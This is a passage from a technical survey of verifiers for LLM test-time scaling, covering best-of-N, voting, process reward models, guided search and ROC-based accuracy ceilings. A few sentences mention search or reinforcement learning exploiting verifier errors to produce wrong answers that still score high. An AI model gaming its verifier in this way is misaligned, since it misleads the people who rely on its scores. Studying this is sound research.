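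Chen, Davis and colleagues also found this rise and fall in practice, with GPT-3.5 as the generator. On high-school physics questions, for example, voting accuracy rose and then declined. When a language model filtered the candidates before the vote, accuracy on the same questions fell and then rose. All their tests used multiple-choice questions, where wrong answers tend to agree because there are only a few options. Wrong answers vary more in mathematics problems with free-form answers. Voting accuracy on MATH and MATH-500 levels off, though these averages can hide many problems on which more votes make the result worse.

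### Newer reward models on the same candidates

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues released their candidates from *Monkey Business* so that others could test better verifiers on them. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used them to test six reward models in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. All six ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark for such models. They scored 10,000 candidates for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs, then simulated best-of-N 1,000 times at each N.

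Coverage again rose quickly, while best-of-N often improved more slowly, levelled off or declined, depending on the generator, the benchmark and the reward model. Declines were especially common with the model RAMO-Llama3.1-8B. Correct candidates scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong candidates often varied more, which gives wrong candidates a better chance of getting the highest score in a large pool. The weak result on MATH was therefore not peculiar to ArmoRM. But this test does not show what a specialised verifier could do, because at least four of the six reward models, those of the Skywork series, are general preference models like ArmoRM.

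The shape of the curve also depends on the generator. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) compares several reward models on candidates from two generators and reports that with the stronger one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, best-of-N stopped improving at a small N for every reward model. With the weaker one, MetaMath-Mistral-7B, it kept improving throughout the range tested. A weak generator often produces no correct candidate in a small pool, so additional samples still fix many failures that no verifier could. A curve that is still rising may therefore reflect a weak generator rather than a good verifier.

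### A verifier that compares the candidates

Most outcome verifiers score each candidate separately. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained one that scores all the candidates together. It uses the generator's internal activations at the final-answer tokens of every candidate, along with which answers are equivalent and how common each one is. The verifier is very small, a single transformer layer on top of the generator, and was trained on 64 solutions to each of 224 mathematics problems.

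They also trained a version with the same architecture that scored one candidate at a time, to test whether comparing candidates helped. The generator was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The table gives selection accuracy on 448 problems from OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, and 448 from the AIME exams of 1983 to 2024.

| Benchmark | Selection rule | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
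|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | Majority voting | 41% | 45% | 47% | 48% |
| OlympiadBench | Verifier, one candidate at a time | 41% | 47% | 49% | 46% |
| OlympiadBench | Verifier, all candidates together | 41% | 47% | 52% | 54% |
| AIME | Majority voting | 27% | 33% | 36% | 36% |
| AIME | Verifier, one candidate at a time | 27% | 38% | 43% | 46% |
| AIME | Verifier, all candidates together | 27% | 38% | 46% | 51% |

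Voting was nearly flat from 16 samples to 64. The verifier that compared candidates was still improving at 64 on all five benchmarks in the study. The single-candidate version lost 2.7 points on OlympiadBench between 16 and 64 samples. That is about 12 problems, a larger difference than the variation between training runs. It did not fall like this on AIME, so the same verifier can keep improving on one benchmark while declining on another.

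Specialised training helped even without comparing candidates. Kim and colleagues also tested a simpler verifier, a two-layer network that also scores candidates one at a time. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 45% with 16 samples to 49% with 64, while voting stayed at 36%. A selector can therefore still gain from more candidates after voting has levelled off.

At 64 samples, adding a score-weighted vote to this simpler verifier raised accuracy on MATH, OlympiadBench and the AMC 12, a competition easier than the AIME, but lowered it on the two hardest sets, AIME and Omni-MATH. On one Omni-MATH problem, the verifier gave its highest score to the only correct candidate out of 16, but the vote returned a more common wrong answer. Voting protects against isolated verifier errors, but it also discards correct answers that appear in very few samples, which are often the only correct ones on hard problems.

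These results show that selection with a verifier trained for the task can keep improving after voting has levelled off, but they only go up to 64 samples. The rules that Brown and colleagues tested flattened at around 100 samples, and the GSM8K verifier began to decline only after 400, so a curve that is still rising at 64 could later level off or fall.

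## Process reward models: scoring steps and guiding search

The GSM8K verifier of 2021 began to lose accuracy after 400 candidates. Two years later, Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model, a verifier that scores each step of a solution. Its lead over majority voting was still widening at 1,860 candidates, which makes it the main counterexample to the idea that selection always levels off early. Because step scores are available before the generator finishes a solution, they can guide a search as well as rank its results.

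### From step labels to one score

Lightman and colleagues used a generator fine-tuned from GPT-4 to write solutions to MATH problems. People then labeled the steps as positive, negative or neutral, nearly always stopping at the first negative one. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The verifier, also fine-tuned from GPT-4, learned to predict the label at the end of each step, so one pass over a solution gives a probability for every step.

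Most of the solutions people labelled had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current version of the verifier. Each contains at least one step that the verifier misjudged. Best-of-N would wrongly return these solutions, so the training data targeted the verifier errors that large N exposes. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

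A solution's score is the product of its step probabilities, which estimates the chance that every step is correct. The invented example below has two candidate solutions with five steps each.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Product | Lowest | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Candidate B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

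The product of the step scores ranks B above A, because A has one doubtful step. The lowest step score also ranks B higher, while the last step's score ranks A higher. The product is biased against long solutions. A candidate with ten steps at 0.93 each would score 0.48, below A, although none of its steps is as doubtful as A's fourth.

In practice, the choice among sensible rules makes little difference. With 1,860 candidates, Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% using the product of the step scores and 77.6% using the lowest score. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested six rules on 23 sets of mathematics problems, with eight candidates per problem. The last, lowest, average and product scores all gave between 72.0% and 72.7%. The highest step score gave 68.8%, because it ignores errors elsewhere in the solution.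 The sum gave 67.6%, because it favors longer solutions.

### A lead that grows with the number of samples

The 78.2% figure is selection accuracy on 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues kept out of training. Their outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting, while the process reward model beat both at every N, by a margin that grew with N. Combining the process model's scores with a vote brought no noticeable gain, whereas the GSM8K verifier needed a vote among its top candidates to avoid losing accuracy at large N. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the process model's accuracy did not fall as the number of samples rose, but the outcome model's fell slightly because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it could score above correct ones.

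The process model could also pick out very rare correct solutions. One problem asks for a simpler form of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The generator solved it in 0.1% of attempts, or about twice in 1,860, and the process model ranked a correct solution first. Majority voting has practically no chance on such a problem unless the wrong answers are all different.

The lead held on newer exam questions, written after the cut-off for the models' pretraining data, with 100 samples per question:

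| Exam | Questions | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

Overall, the process model answered about 21 more questions correctly than the outcome model. The outcome model beat voting only on the AMC, a mathematics competition, and lost to it on all three AP exams, which test high-school students on college-level material.

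These results do not isolate the effect of step labels, because the two verifiers had different training sets. The outcome model was trained on 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem, a set about ten times as large as PRM800K and with no overlap. PRM800K consisted mostly of deliberately chosen hard cases. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, which the large process reward model labelled in place of humans. Step labels gave better results than whole-solution labels at every training-set size. Whole-solution labels from the large model also gave better results than labels from the answer key, so part of the outcome model's usual disadvantage comes from training on solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

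The counterexample is real, but the conditions were favourable because the training and test solutions came from the same generator and the problems came from the same benchmark. Without a coverage figure for this generator, it is also unclear how much a perfect selector would have added. The verifier still made mistakes that a careful reader would catch. In one problem about exchanging coloured balls between two bags, it accepted a solution that counted 5 favourable outcomes instead of 10, giving a probability of 1/6 instead of 1/3.

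### Step labels without human readers

Human step labels are expensive, so most later process reward models learned from automatic ones. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a labeling method that needs only the correct final answer to each problem. It cuts a solution off after a given step, has a language model complete it several times, and checks how often these completions, called rollouts, reach the right answer. Reranking candidates with a verifier trained on these labels raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on MATH from 33.0% to 43.5%.

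Testing every step of a long solution takes many rollouts. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the number with a binary search that tests the middle of the solution first. If any rollout from there succeeds, the first error must come later, and if none does, it must come earlier. With 8 rollouts per test, a 16-step solution needs about 32 rollouts instead of 128.

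These labels can be wrong in both directions. If the model has a 20% chance of reaching the right answer from a correct partial solution, all 8 rollouts fail 17% of the time, and a correct step gets a negative label. A faulty step gets a positive label if a single rollout repairs the mistake or reaches the right answer by luck. Unlike human labels, these labels estimate whether this particular model can reach the right answer from a given step, so a sound but difficult approach can score lower than an easy one.

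The effect of label type depends on how the verifier is used. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares verifiers trained on different kinds of labels. For best-of-N, averaged over seven benchmarks, training on 860,000 rollout-labelled examples gave 65.9%, and training on 264,000 human-labelled ones gave 64.9%. For locating the first error in a solution, human labels were best despite being the smallest set, labels from a model judge came second, and rollout labels were worst. A verifier can thus rank finished solutions well but be poor at locating their errors, and search depends much more on the ability to locate errors.

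### Locating the first error

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of how well a verifier finds errors, because most steps are correct. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, tested a 72-billion-parameter model as a judge on 1,152 steps from PRM800K, of which 11.2% contained errors. The judge was right on about 79% of the steps, while labeling every step correct would have been right on 89%.

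*ProcessBench* (2024), a standard test with 3,400 solutions, avoids this problem. The verifier must identify the first wrong step or indicate that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on fully correct ones. A verifier that accepts every solution gets 0% on the faulty ones and 100% on the correct ones, so its F1 is 0.

Among the benchmark's solutions with a correct final answer, the share with at least one wrong step was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, another set of olympiad problems. On hard problems, coverage measured by final answers can therefore greatly overstate how often a generator produces a valid solution, and an outcome reward model is trained on many wrong labels.

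Verifiers trained on automatic labels do poorly on this test, especially on harder problems. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports F1 scores of 35.2 on GSM8K, 38.8 on MATH, 17.9 on OlympiadBench and 18.9 on Omni-MATH for a verifier trained on rollout labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports very low scores for a verifier trained on pseudo-labels, and the best overall result for one trained with large-scale step supervision.

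Strong results on ProcessBench do not carry over to solutions by stronger generators. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) collects 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps, and also counted a step as wrong if it lacked justification or built on an earlier mistake. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. GPT-5 scored 69.7 on Hard2Verify when asked for the first wrong step, and 75.7 when asked to grade every step.

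Weak verifiers failed by accepting nearly every step, so their true-positive and false-positive rates on steps both approached 1. One accepted a proof of a general claim even though the proof covered only a single input. Such a verifier gives almost no guidance, since it assigns high scores to good and bad steps alike. The verifiers in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

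### Why pruning errors cost more

Beam search uses step scores while the generator is still writing. For example, the generator writes 32 possible first steps, and the verifier keeps the four highest-scoring ones. The generator then writes eight continuations of each, for a total of 32, and the verifier again keeps the top four. This repeats until the solutions are complete. The aim is to concentrate computation on promising beginnings. A model judge that compares partial solutions could also provide the scores, but the main experiments use trained reward models.

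When a verifier misranks finished candidates, the correct one stays in the pool, where a vote or a better verifier could still select it. But if beam search discards a correct partial solution, the system never completes it, and this error can occur at every step. If the verifier keeps at least one correct partial solution with probability 95% at each step, and errors at different steps are independent, the probability that one remains is 60% after 10 steps and 36% after 20. When none remains, the failure looks like a lack of coverage, although the verifier caused it.

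*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared beam search with independent sampling on 500 MATH problems. The generator was Google's PaLM 2-S*, and the process reward model learned from rollout labels. Both methods chose the final answer by a vote weighted by that reward model's scores, without an answer key. Beam search was better with few samples, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew toward 256 samples, and it eventually fell behind.

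The average hides large differences by difficulty. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by the generator's own success rate:

- On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while independent sampling did not.
- On the third and fourth groups, beam search was consistently better.
- On the hardest group, neither method made meaningful progress.

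They attribute the decline on easy problems to overoptimisation. The verifier is mostly right on these problems, so a harder search mainly finds solutions that exploit its remaining errors. Some of the solutions it found were repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. Choosing the better method for each difficulty level nearly matched independent sampling with as little as a quarter of the samples. That figure excludes the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty.

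*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) measured coverage instead, which amounts to selection by an oracle. It compared search guided by a process reward model with plain sampling at equal numbers of finished solutions, although the search also generated eight candidates at each step for every one it kept. On GSM8K, guided search was more than 20 points ahead with one finished solution, but it was behind at 16 solutions and about 5 points lower at 32. On MATH, it was nearly 30 points behind at 32.

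The deficit came mainly from pruning. Yu and colleagues traced failures in searches guided by an outcome value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the generator had produced partial solutions that could still succeed, but the value model discarded all of them at some step. Choosing partial solutions almost at random, instead of taking the top-ranked ones, raised the chance of keeping a usable one by 6 percentage points on MATH and by 11 on difficulty levels absent from the training data. One likely reason is that the top-ranked partial solutions resemble each other and share the same mistake.

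The two studies seem to disagree about hard problems, where Snell and colleagues found some of the largest gains from search and Yu and colleagues some of the largest losses. But they measured different things:

| | Snell and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Cinquin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Selection accuracy | Coverage | Selection accuracy |
| Final choice | Reward model | Oracle | Reward model |
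| Compared at | Equal generation budget | Equal number of finished solutions | Fixed settings; search used more tokens |
| Result for search | Ahead at small budgets, behind at large ones | Ahead at first, behind by 4 to 16 solutions in the examples given | No significant gain over best-of-8 |

Coverage figures count every rare success from plain sampling, as if an oracle chose the final answer. A system that must choose with the same imperfect verifier that guides its pruning would miss many of those successes, so pruning reduces its accuracy less than the coverage figures suggest. The coverage comparison applies directly to formal proofs, where a sound checker can recognise any correct proof.

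Cinquin and colleagues provide a check with a newer generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and its matching reward model. Their best beam search reached 71.9%, against 72.7% for best-of-8 and 71.4% for majority voting. The correlation between scores and correct final answers was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but 0.37 ten steps earlier, so the scores were less reliable at the earlier steps, where a pruning error discards more possible continuations. Coverage was 79.8%, which means that 20.2% of problems had no correct candidate. Best-of-8 selected a wrong answer on another 7.1%, even though a correct candidate was available. With eight samples from this generator, a perfect verifier would have fixed only about a quarter of the failures.

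### Recovering from a bad step score

One remedy for search that relies too heavily on noisy scores is to allow for the noise. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) finds that, as solutions get longer, noisy scores increasingly lead the search toward partial solutions that cannot succeed. Its selection rule accounts for plausible errors in the scores and improves guided search without further training.

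Another remedy is to let the search backtrack. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) shows mathematically how small errors build up when the search cannot backtrack. In the paper's example, a generator writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is correct if it contains no c. The ideal system would return all correct strings equally often. Suppose the verifier scores every partial string that ends in a 10% too high. Guided letter by letter, the system then writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This is hard to notice in a string of 100 letters, but a string of 10,000 has about 238 too many a's, nearly five standard deviations above the ideal average. At that length the system almost never produces a typical correct string, even though every string it writes is correct.

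Their algorithm, VGB, moves between partial texts at random and can delete the last step as well as add one. Let V be the verifier's score for a partial text. The weight for going back is the score of the current text, and the weight for adding a step is the generator's probability of that step times the score of the extended text. Suppose that the current text scores 0.3 and has two equally likely continuations that score 0.2 and 0.4. The weights for going forward are 0.1 and 0.2, so going back and going forward are equally likely. If the continuations score only 0.02 and 0.04, the forward weights add up to 0.03 and the algorithm goes back 91% of the time. A text that looked promising but leads nowhere therefore does not trap it. (For technical reasons, the algorithm also stays where it is half the time.)

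Errors in the intermediate scores eventually cancel out. Let π(z) be the generator's probability of writing the text z, and V(z) the score of z. In the long run, the algorithm moves from z's parent to z as often as it moves back, at a rate proportional to π(z)·V(z). A finished text has no continuations, so the time spent on it is also proportional to π(z)·V(z), whatever scores the partial texts had. If V is 1 for correct finished texts and 0 for wrong ones, the algorithm returns correct texts in the same proportions as the generator would.

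To achieve this guarantee for texts of H steps, with verifier errors within a fixed factor, the algorithm needs on the order of H² moves per run and may have to run about H times before it stops on a finished text. A modified version reduces the total to about H² moves. The guarantee also requires exact scores for finished texts. Without them, Rohatgi and colleagues still prove that errors do not build up with length in the same way, but the algorithm's output no longer converges to the ideal distribution.

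Their experiments used balanced brackets, test cases for a simple Python function and sentences without the letter e, but no mathematics problems. On the Python task, backtracking reduced the error in the distribution of test-case lengths from 92 to 70 and made little difference to the other two measures. Most of the benefits required extra computation. Backtracking can undo bad decisions during search, but a mathematics system with only a learned verifier would still need a reliable way to judge the finished solution.

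## The ceiling that verifier errors set

The precision ceiling is the limit that selection accuracy approaches as N grows. It is easiest to calculate for a single problem when the verifier accepts or rejects each candidate and the system returns one of the accepted candidates at random.

### Accepting or rejecting

Let p be the generator's single-sample accuracy on the problem, t the verifier's true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate. Iyengar defines two probabilities for a single candidate:

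a = t·p (the candidate is correct and accepted)

s = t·p + f·(1 − p) (the candidate is accepted, whether correct or wrong)

Since a random choice among the accepted candidates is equivalent to taking the first one, the system returns candidate number i, and it is correct, with probability (1 − s)^(i−1)·a: the verifier must reject the i − 1 candidates before it. Adding this up for i from 1 to N gives

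selection accuracy = (a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the verifier's precision on this problem, and the second is the chance that it accepts at least one of the N samples. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the ceiling is a/s.

Suppose the generator solves a problem 5% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates. The table compares false-positive rates of 5% and 0.5%.

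| N | Coverage | Selection accuracy, f = 5% | Selection accuracy, f = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 30.2% | 36.2% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 41.7% | 57.9% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 48.3% | 83.4% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 48.6% | 89.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 48.6% | 90.5% |

Of every 100 candidates, 95 are wrong, so a false-positive rate of 5% means the verifier accepts 4.75 wrong candidates on average, along with 4.5 of the 5 correct ones. A random accepted candidate is therefore right slightly less than half the time. The system fails on more than half of its attempts at the problem, even though 100 samples almost always include a correct candidate.

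At N = 100, doubling the number of samples adds only 0.003 percentage points, while cutting the false-positive rate f to 0.5% adds 41. At N = 10, doubling N adds 11 points and the better verifier adds only 6. In this example, the better verifier helps more than doubling N from about 14 candidates on. Iyengar proves that, in general, false positives lower selection accuracy by at most N·f, compared with a verifier that has the same true-positive rate and never accepts a wrong candidate. This explains why they matter little while N is far below 1/f.

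### What raises the ceiling

The ceiling is simpler to work with in odds, the ratio of right to wrong. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Dividing a by s − a gives

final odds = starting odds × t/f

In the example t/f is 18, so the final odds are 18 to 19, or 48.6%. The ceiling depends only on the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate, not on either rate alone. A verifier that accepts 45% of correct candidates and 0.25% of wrong ones has the same 90.5% ceiling as one that accepts 90% and 0.5%, though it needs about twice as many samples. Raising the true-positive rate from 90% to 100% would only lift the ceiling from 48.6% to 51.3%, but the false-positive rate can fall by a factor of ten or a hundred.

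A better generator also raises the ceiling. If p doubles to 10%, the starting odds are 1 to 9 and the ceiling is 66.7%, about the same as from halving the false-positive rate. The ceiling is therefore lowest on problems the generator rarely solves. With the original verifier and p = 0.5%, coverage at 1,000 samples is 99.3%, but selection accuracy is only 8.3%. A large N extends coverage to problems like these. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes the same point about collecting training data, where the first answer to pass the verifier is more likely to be a false positive the more attempts the problem took.

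Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive an equivalent formula by measuring how far a system that takes the first accepted candidate falls short of a perfect one. They express this shortfall in terms of t − f, known as Youden's index, a common summary of a test's quality. With the example's numbers, their formula also gives 48.6%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% almost doubles the ceiling but raises the index only from 0.85 to 0.895.

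### Scores and the ROC curve

Most learned verifiers output a score, which a threshold converts into a decision to accept or reject. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate (vertical axis) against the false-positive rate (horizontal axis) for every threshold. It starts at the origin, where the verifier rejects everything, and ends at the top right corner, where it accepts everything. Random scores would give a diagonal line between these two points. A perfect verifier's curve would go straight up the left edge and then along the top.

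Verifiers A and B are invented examples that give only three scores. The table lists how often each verifier gives each score to correct and to wrong candidates.

| Score | Correct, verifier A | Wrong, verifier A | Correct, verifier B | Wrong, verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 38% | 2% | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| Medium | 52% | 3% | 55.8% | 4.8% |
| Low | 10% | 95% | 10% | 95% |

If the threshold is "medium", both verifiers accept 90% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones, like the verifier in the first example. They differ only in how they divide the accepted candidates between "high" and "medium". At the origin, the slope of verifier A's curve is 38/2 = 19, and the slope of verifier B's is 34.2/0.2 = 171.

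For best-of-N with ties broken at random, Iyengar gives selection accuracy as a sum over the score levels b, from low to high:

Σ (R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) · (precision at level b)

Here R_b is the share of all candidates that score at level b or lower, and R is 0 below the lowest level. The expression in the first bracket is the chance that the best of N candidates lies exactly at level b. With p = 5%, the formula gives:

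| N | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 19.7% |
| 10 | 30.6% | 32.9% |
| 100 | 49.9% | 82.4% |
| No limit | 50% | 90% |

When N is large, the pool nearly always contains a high-scoring candidate, so the accuracy of the selected answer depends only on the fraction of high-scoring candidates that are correct. For verifier A, 1.9% of all candidates score high and are correct, and another 1.9% score high but are wrong, so the ceiling is 50%.

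### The slope at the origin

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, a paper presented at ICLR 2026, prove the general result for scores on a continuous scale. Best-of-N fails when one candidate is wrong and outscores the other N − 1. Describe a wrong candidate by the share f of wrong candidates that score higher than it does, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Another candidate scores lower with probability

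ψ(f) = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − t(f))

where t(f) is the height of the ROC curve at f. Any of the N candidates could be the wrong winner, so

selection accuracy = 1 − (1 − p)·N·∫ ψ(f)^(N−1) df

with the integral running from 0 to 1. For a perfect verifier t(f) is always 1, and the formula reduces to coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^N.

When N is large, ψ(f)^(N−1) is practically zero unless f is of the order of 1/N or smaller. Only the left edge of the ROC curve still matters. If the curve leaves the origin with slope m, then t(f) is about m·f there, the integral is about 1/(N(1 − p + pm)), and selection accuracy approaches

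pm / (pm + 1 − p)

The final odds equal the starting odds times m, the slope at the origin, which replaces t/f in the earlier rule. For a problem with p = 5%, the ceiling is 50% with a slope of 19, 90% with a slope of 171, and 99% with a slope of 1,881.

The curve's slope at any threshold is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often correct candidates receive that score as wrong ones do (*Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection*, 2026). The slope at the origin is this ratio for the highest scores. If some correct candidates score higher than any wrong candidate, the curve starts partway up the left edge and the ceiling is 100%, however many mistakes the verifier makes at lower scores.

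Sampling until a candidate's score passes a threshold approaches the same ceiling as best-of-N as the threshold rises toward the top of the score range. Dorner and colleagues prove that, at the same average number of samples, this method is at least as accurate as best-of-N if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that a higher score always indicates a better chance of being correct. The advantage comes from stopping as soon as a candidate passes, which leaves more samples for the runs that need them. If each sample has a 5% chance of being correct and the verifier is perfect, sampling until acceptance takes 20 samples on average and is always right, while best-of-20 is right 64% of the time.

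The ceiling may also apply to training. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a generator is trained by reinforcement learning to satisfy an accept-or-reject verifier, the optimum approaches the distribution of first accepted candidates as the penalty for departing from the original generator goes to zero. A model trained to that optimum would learn to produce the wrong answers that the verifier accepts along with the right ones, though real training may stop well short of it.

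### Why average accuracy misleads

Plain accuracy is as poor a guide for whole candidates as for single steps. In the first example, the weaker verifier judges 94.75% of candidates correctly, but a verifier that rejected every candidate would judge 95% correctly.

The area under the ROC curve is a better measure. It equals the chance that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one, with ties counting half. For verifiers A and B it is 92.6% and 93.3%, so a benchmark that compared pairs of candidates would rate them about equal. Yet their ceilings are 40 points apart. The area fully determines what the second sample adds, because with two candidates the selector makes a difference only when one is correct and the other is wrong:

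gain from N = 1 to N = 2 = p² + 2p(1 − p)·(area) − p

As N grows, the returned candidate comes from a smaller part of the score range. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at N = 64, about half of all returned candidates come from the top 1% of scores. An average over all candidates gives that top 1% almost no weight.

Two verifiers with the same average error can have very different ceilings. Suppose a correct candidate's score is 1 plus random noise, a wrong one's is 0 plus the same kind of noise, and the noise averages 0.34 in size. If the noise is normally distributed, large errors are so rare that a very high score almost guarantees a correct candidate, and the ceiling is 100%. If it follows a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink only exponentially, the likelihood ratio never exceeds e^(1/0.34), or about 19, so the ceiling for a problem with p = 5%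 is 50%. Gui and colleagues derive this dependence on the tails for noise in general, and show that with still heavier tails, selection eventually gives no benefit.

Even when the ceiling is 100%, getting close to it may take many samples. Yano and colleagues show that when scores are normally distributed, the remaining error can shrink only polynomially with the number of samples, N, whereas with a perfect selector it would shrink exponentially.

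In practice, verifiers that are accurate on average are often also accurate on the candidates they score highest. Gui and colleagues found that, on real candidate pools, a measure of accuracy at the top of the score range predicted where a limit on N would help about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did. Good average accuracy is therefore some evidence of a high ceiling, but only a test on the highest-scoring candidates can establish it.

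### Why small N does not predict large N

With up to five samples per problem, verifiers A and B are within 0.6 points of each other, so a developer who tested no further could not tell that they differ by 32 points at N = 100. Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any imperfect verifier and any tested range of N, a second verifier gives almost the same accuracy throughout that range but approaches 100% as N grows without bound, and a third gives almost the same accuracy but approaches zero.

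The proof changes only a small part of the ROC curve next to the origin. Suppose this part covers the top-scoring 0.01% of wrong candidates. One modified verifier ranks these above every correct candidate, so its selection accuracy falls toward zero as N grows. The other ranks the correct candidates from the same score range above every wrong one, so its selection accuracy rises toward 100%. At N = 10, either change shifts selection accuracy by less than 0.2 points, because the pool almost never contains a candidate from that range.

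If the ROC curve is concave, accuracy cannot fall as N grows, so the accuracy measured so far is a lower bound on the ceiling. But even then, results at small N put no useful upper bound on the ceiling.

By the same arithmetic, measuring large-N performance directly takes many samples. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) consider a rare answer that outscores everything else in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*. If it appears once in about 680 draws, it is in 9% of pools of 64 candidates, so it can change accuracy at N = 64 by up to 9 points. A test with a few hundred candidates could easily miss it.

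Confirming a high ceiling takes a similar amount of testing. For p = 5% and a true-positive rate of 90%, a ceiling of 90% requires a false-positive rate of at most 0.53%. To establish that with 95% confidence, the verifier would have to reject about 570 wrong candidates in a row. For a problem that the generator solves once in a thousand attempts, it would have to reject about 30,000.

Forecasts are still possible with further assumptions. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) predicts the highest score among many candidates from a small sample by assuming that the upper tail of the scores is normally distributed. But it does not predict whether the highest-scoring candidate is correct.

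Iyengar forecasts selection accuracy itself, and the results depend on the selection rule. For a simulated verifier that accepts or rejects, forecasts from 32 samples per problem had an average error of 1.9 points at up to 8,192 samples. A power law fitted to the same data was off by 7.6 points because it kept predicting growth after accuracy had levelled off. For real unit tests on CodeContests, the errors were 2.1 and 2.8 points.

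Forecasting was harder when the system returned the top-scoring candidate. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar used six agent runs per issue to predict accuracy for up to 16 runs. A plain power law had an average error of 1.6 points, compared with 3.3 for the model of the verifier. That model's forecast for 16 runs was 2.4 points too high when it used the observed tails of the scores and 7.4 points too low when it assumed normal tails. An accept-or-reject forecast needs only two acceptance rates, which a modest labelled sample can estimate, but a forecast for the top-scoring candidate depends on the tails, where such a sample has the fewest candidates.

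### Tests on GSM8K and MATH-500

Dorner and colleagues tested their formulas with Qwen3 and Llama models as both generators and verifiers. The verifier reasoned about each solution and then scored it from 0 to 10. In many of the tests, it did this five times per solution and they averaged the scores. For each of a few GSM8K questions, they drew and scored 1,000 solutions, estimated the ROC curves, and compared the predicted accuracy with the accuracy of simulated runs of best-of-N and of sampling until acceptance.

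The predictions closely matched the simulated runs. On one question where the mismatch was visible, it was below one percentage point. But both the ROC curves and the simulated runs came from the same 1,000 solutions, so the close match mainly confirms that the formulas are correct. It does not test whether a ROC curve estimated on one sample predicts accuracy on another.

The extrapolation problem appeared in practice on one question. With Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, the different verifiers gave nearly the same best-of-N accuracy up to N = 3, after which the results diverged. Their ROC curves were similar near the top right corner but had different slopes near the origin.

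They also ran both methods on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as verifiers. On both sets, sampling until acceptance was more accurate than best-of-N at first, but the difference disappeared as the number of samples grew. On GSM8K, the two verifiers performed equally well with few samples but noticeably differently with more. Sampling until acceptance stopped after at most 25 attempts, so the experiment shows verifiers diverging within a practical range of N but gives little evidence about their ceilings.

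### Many problems, different error rates

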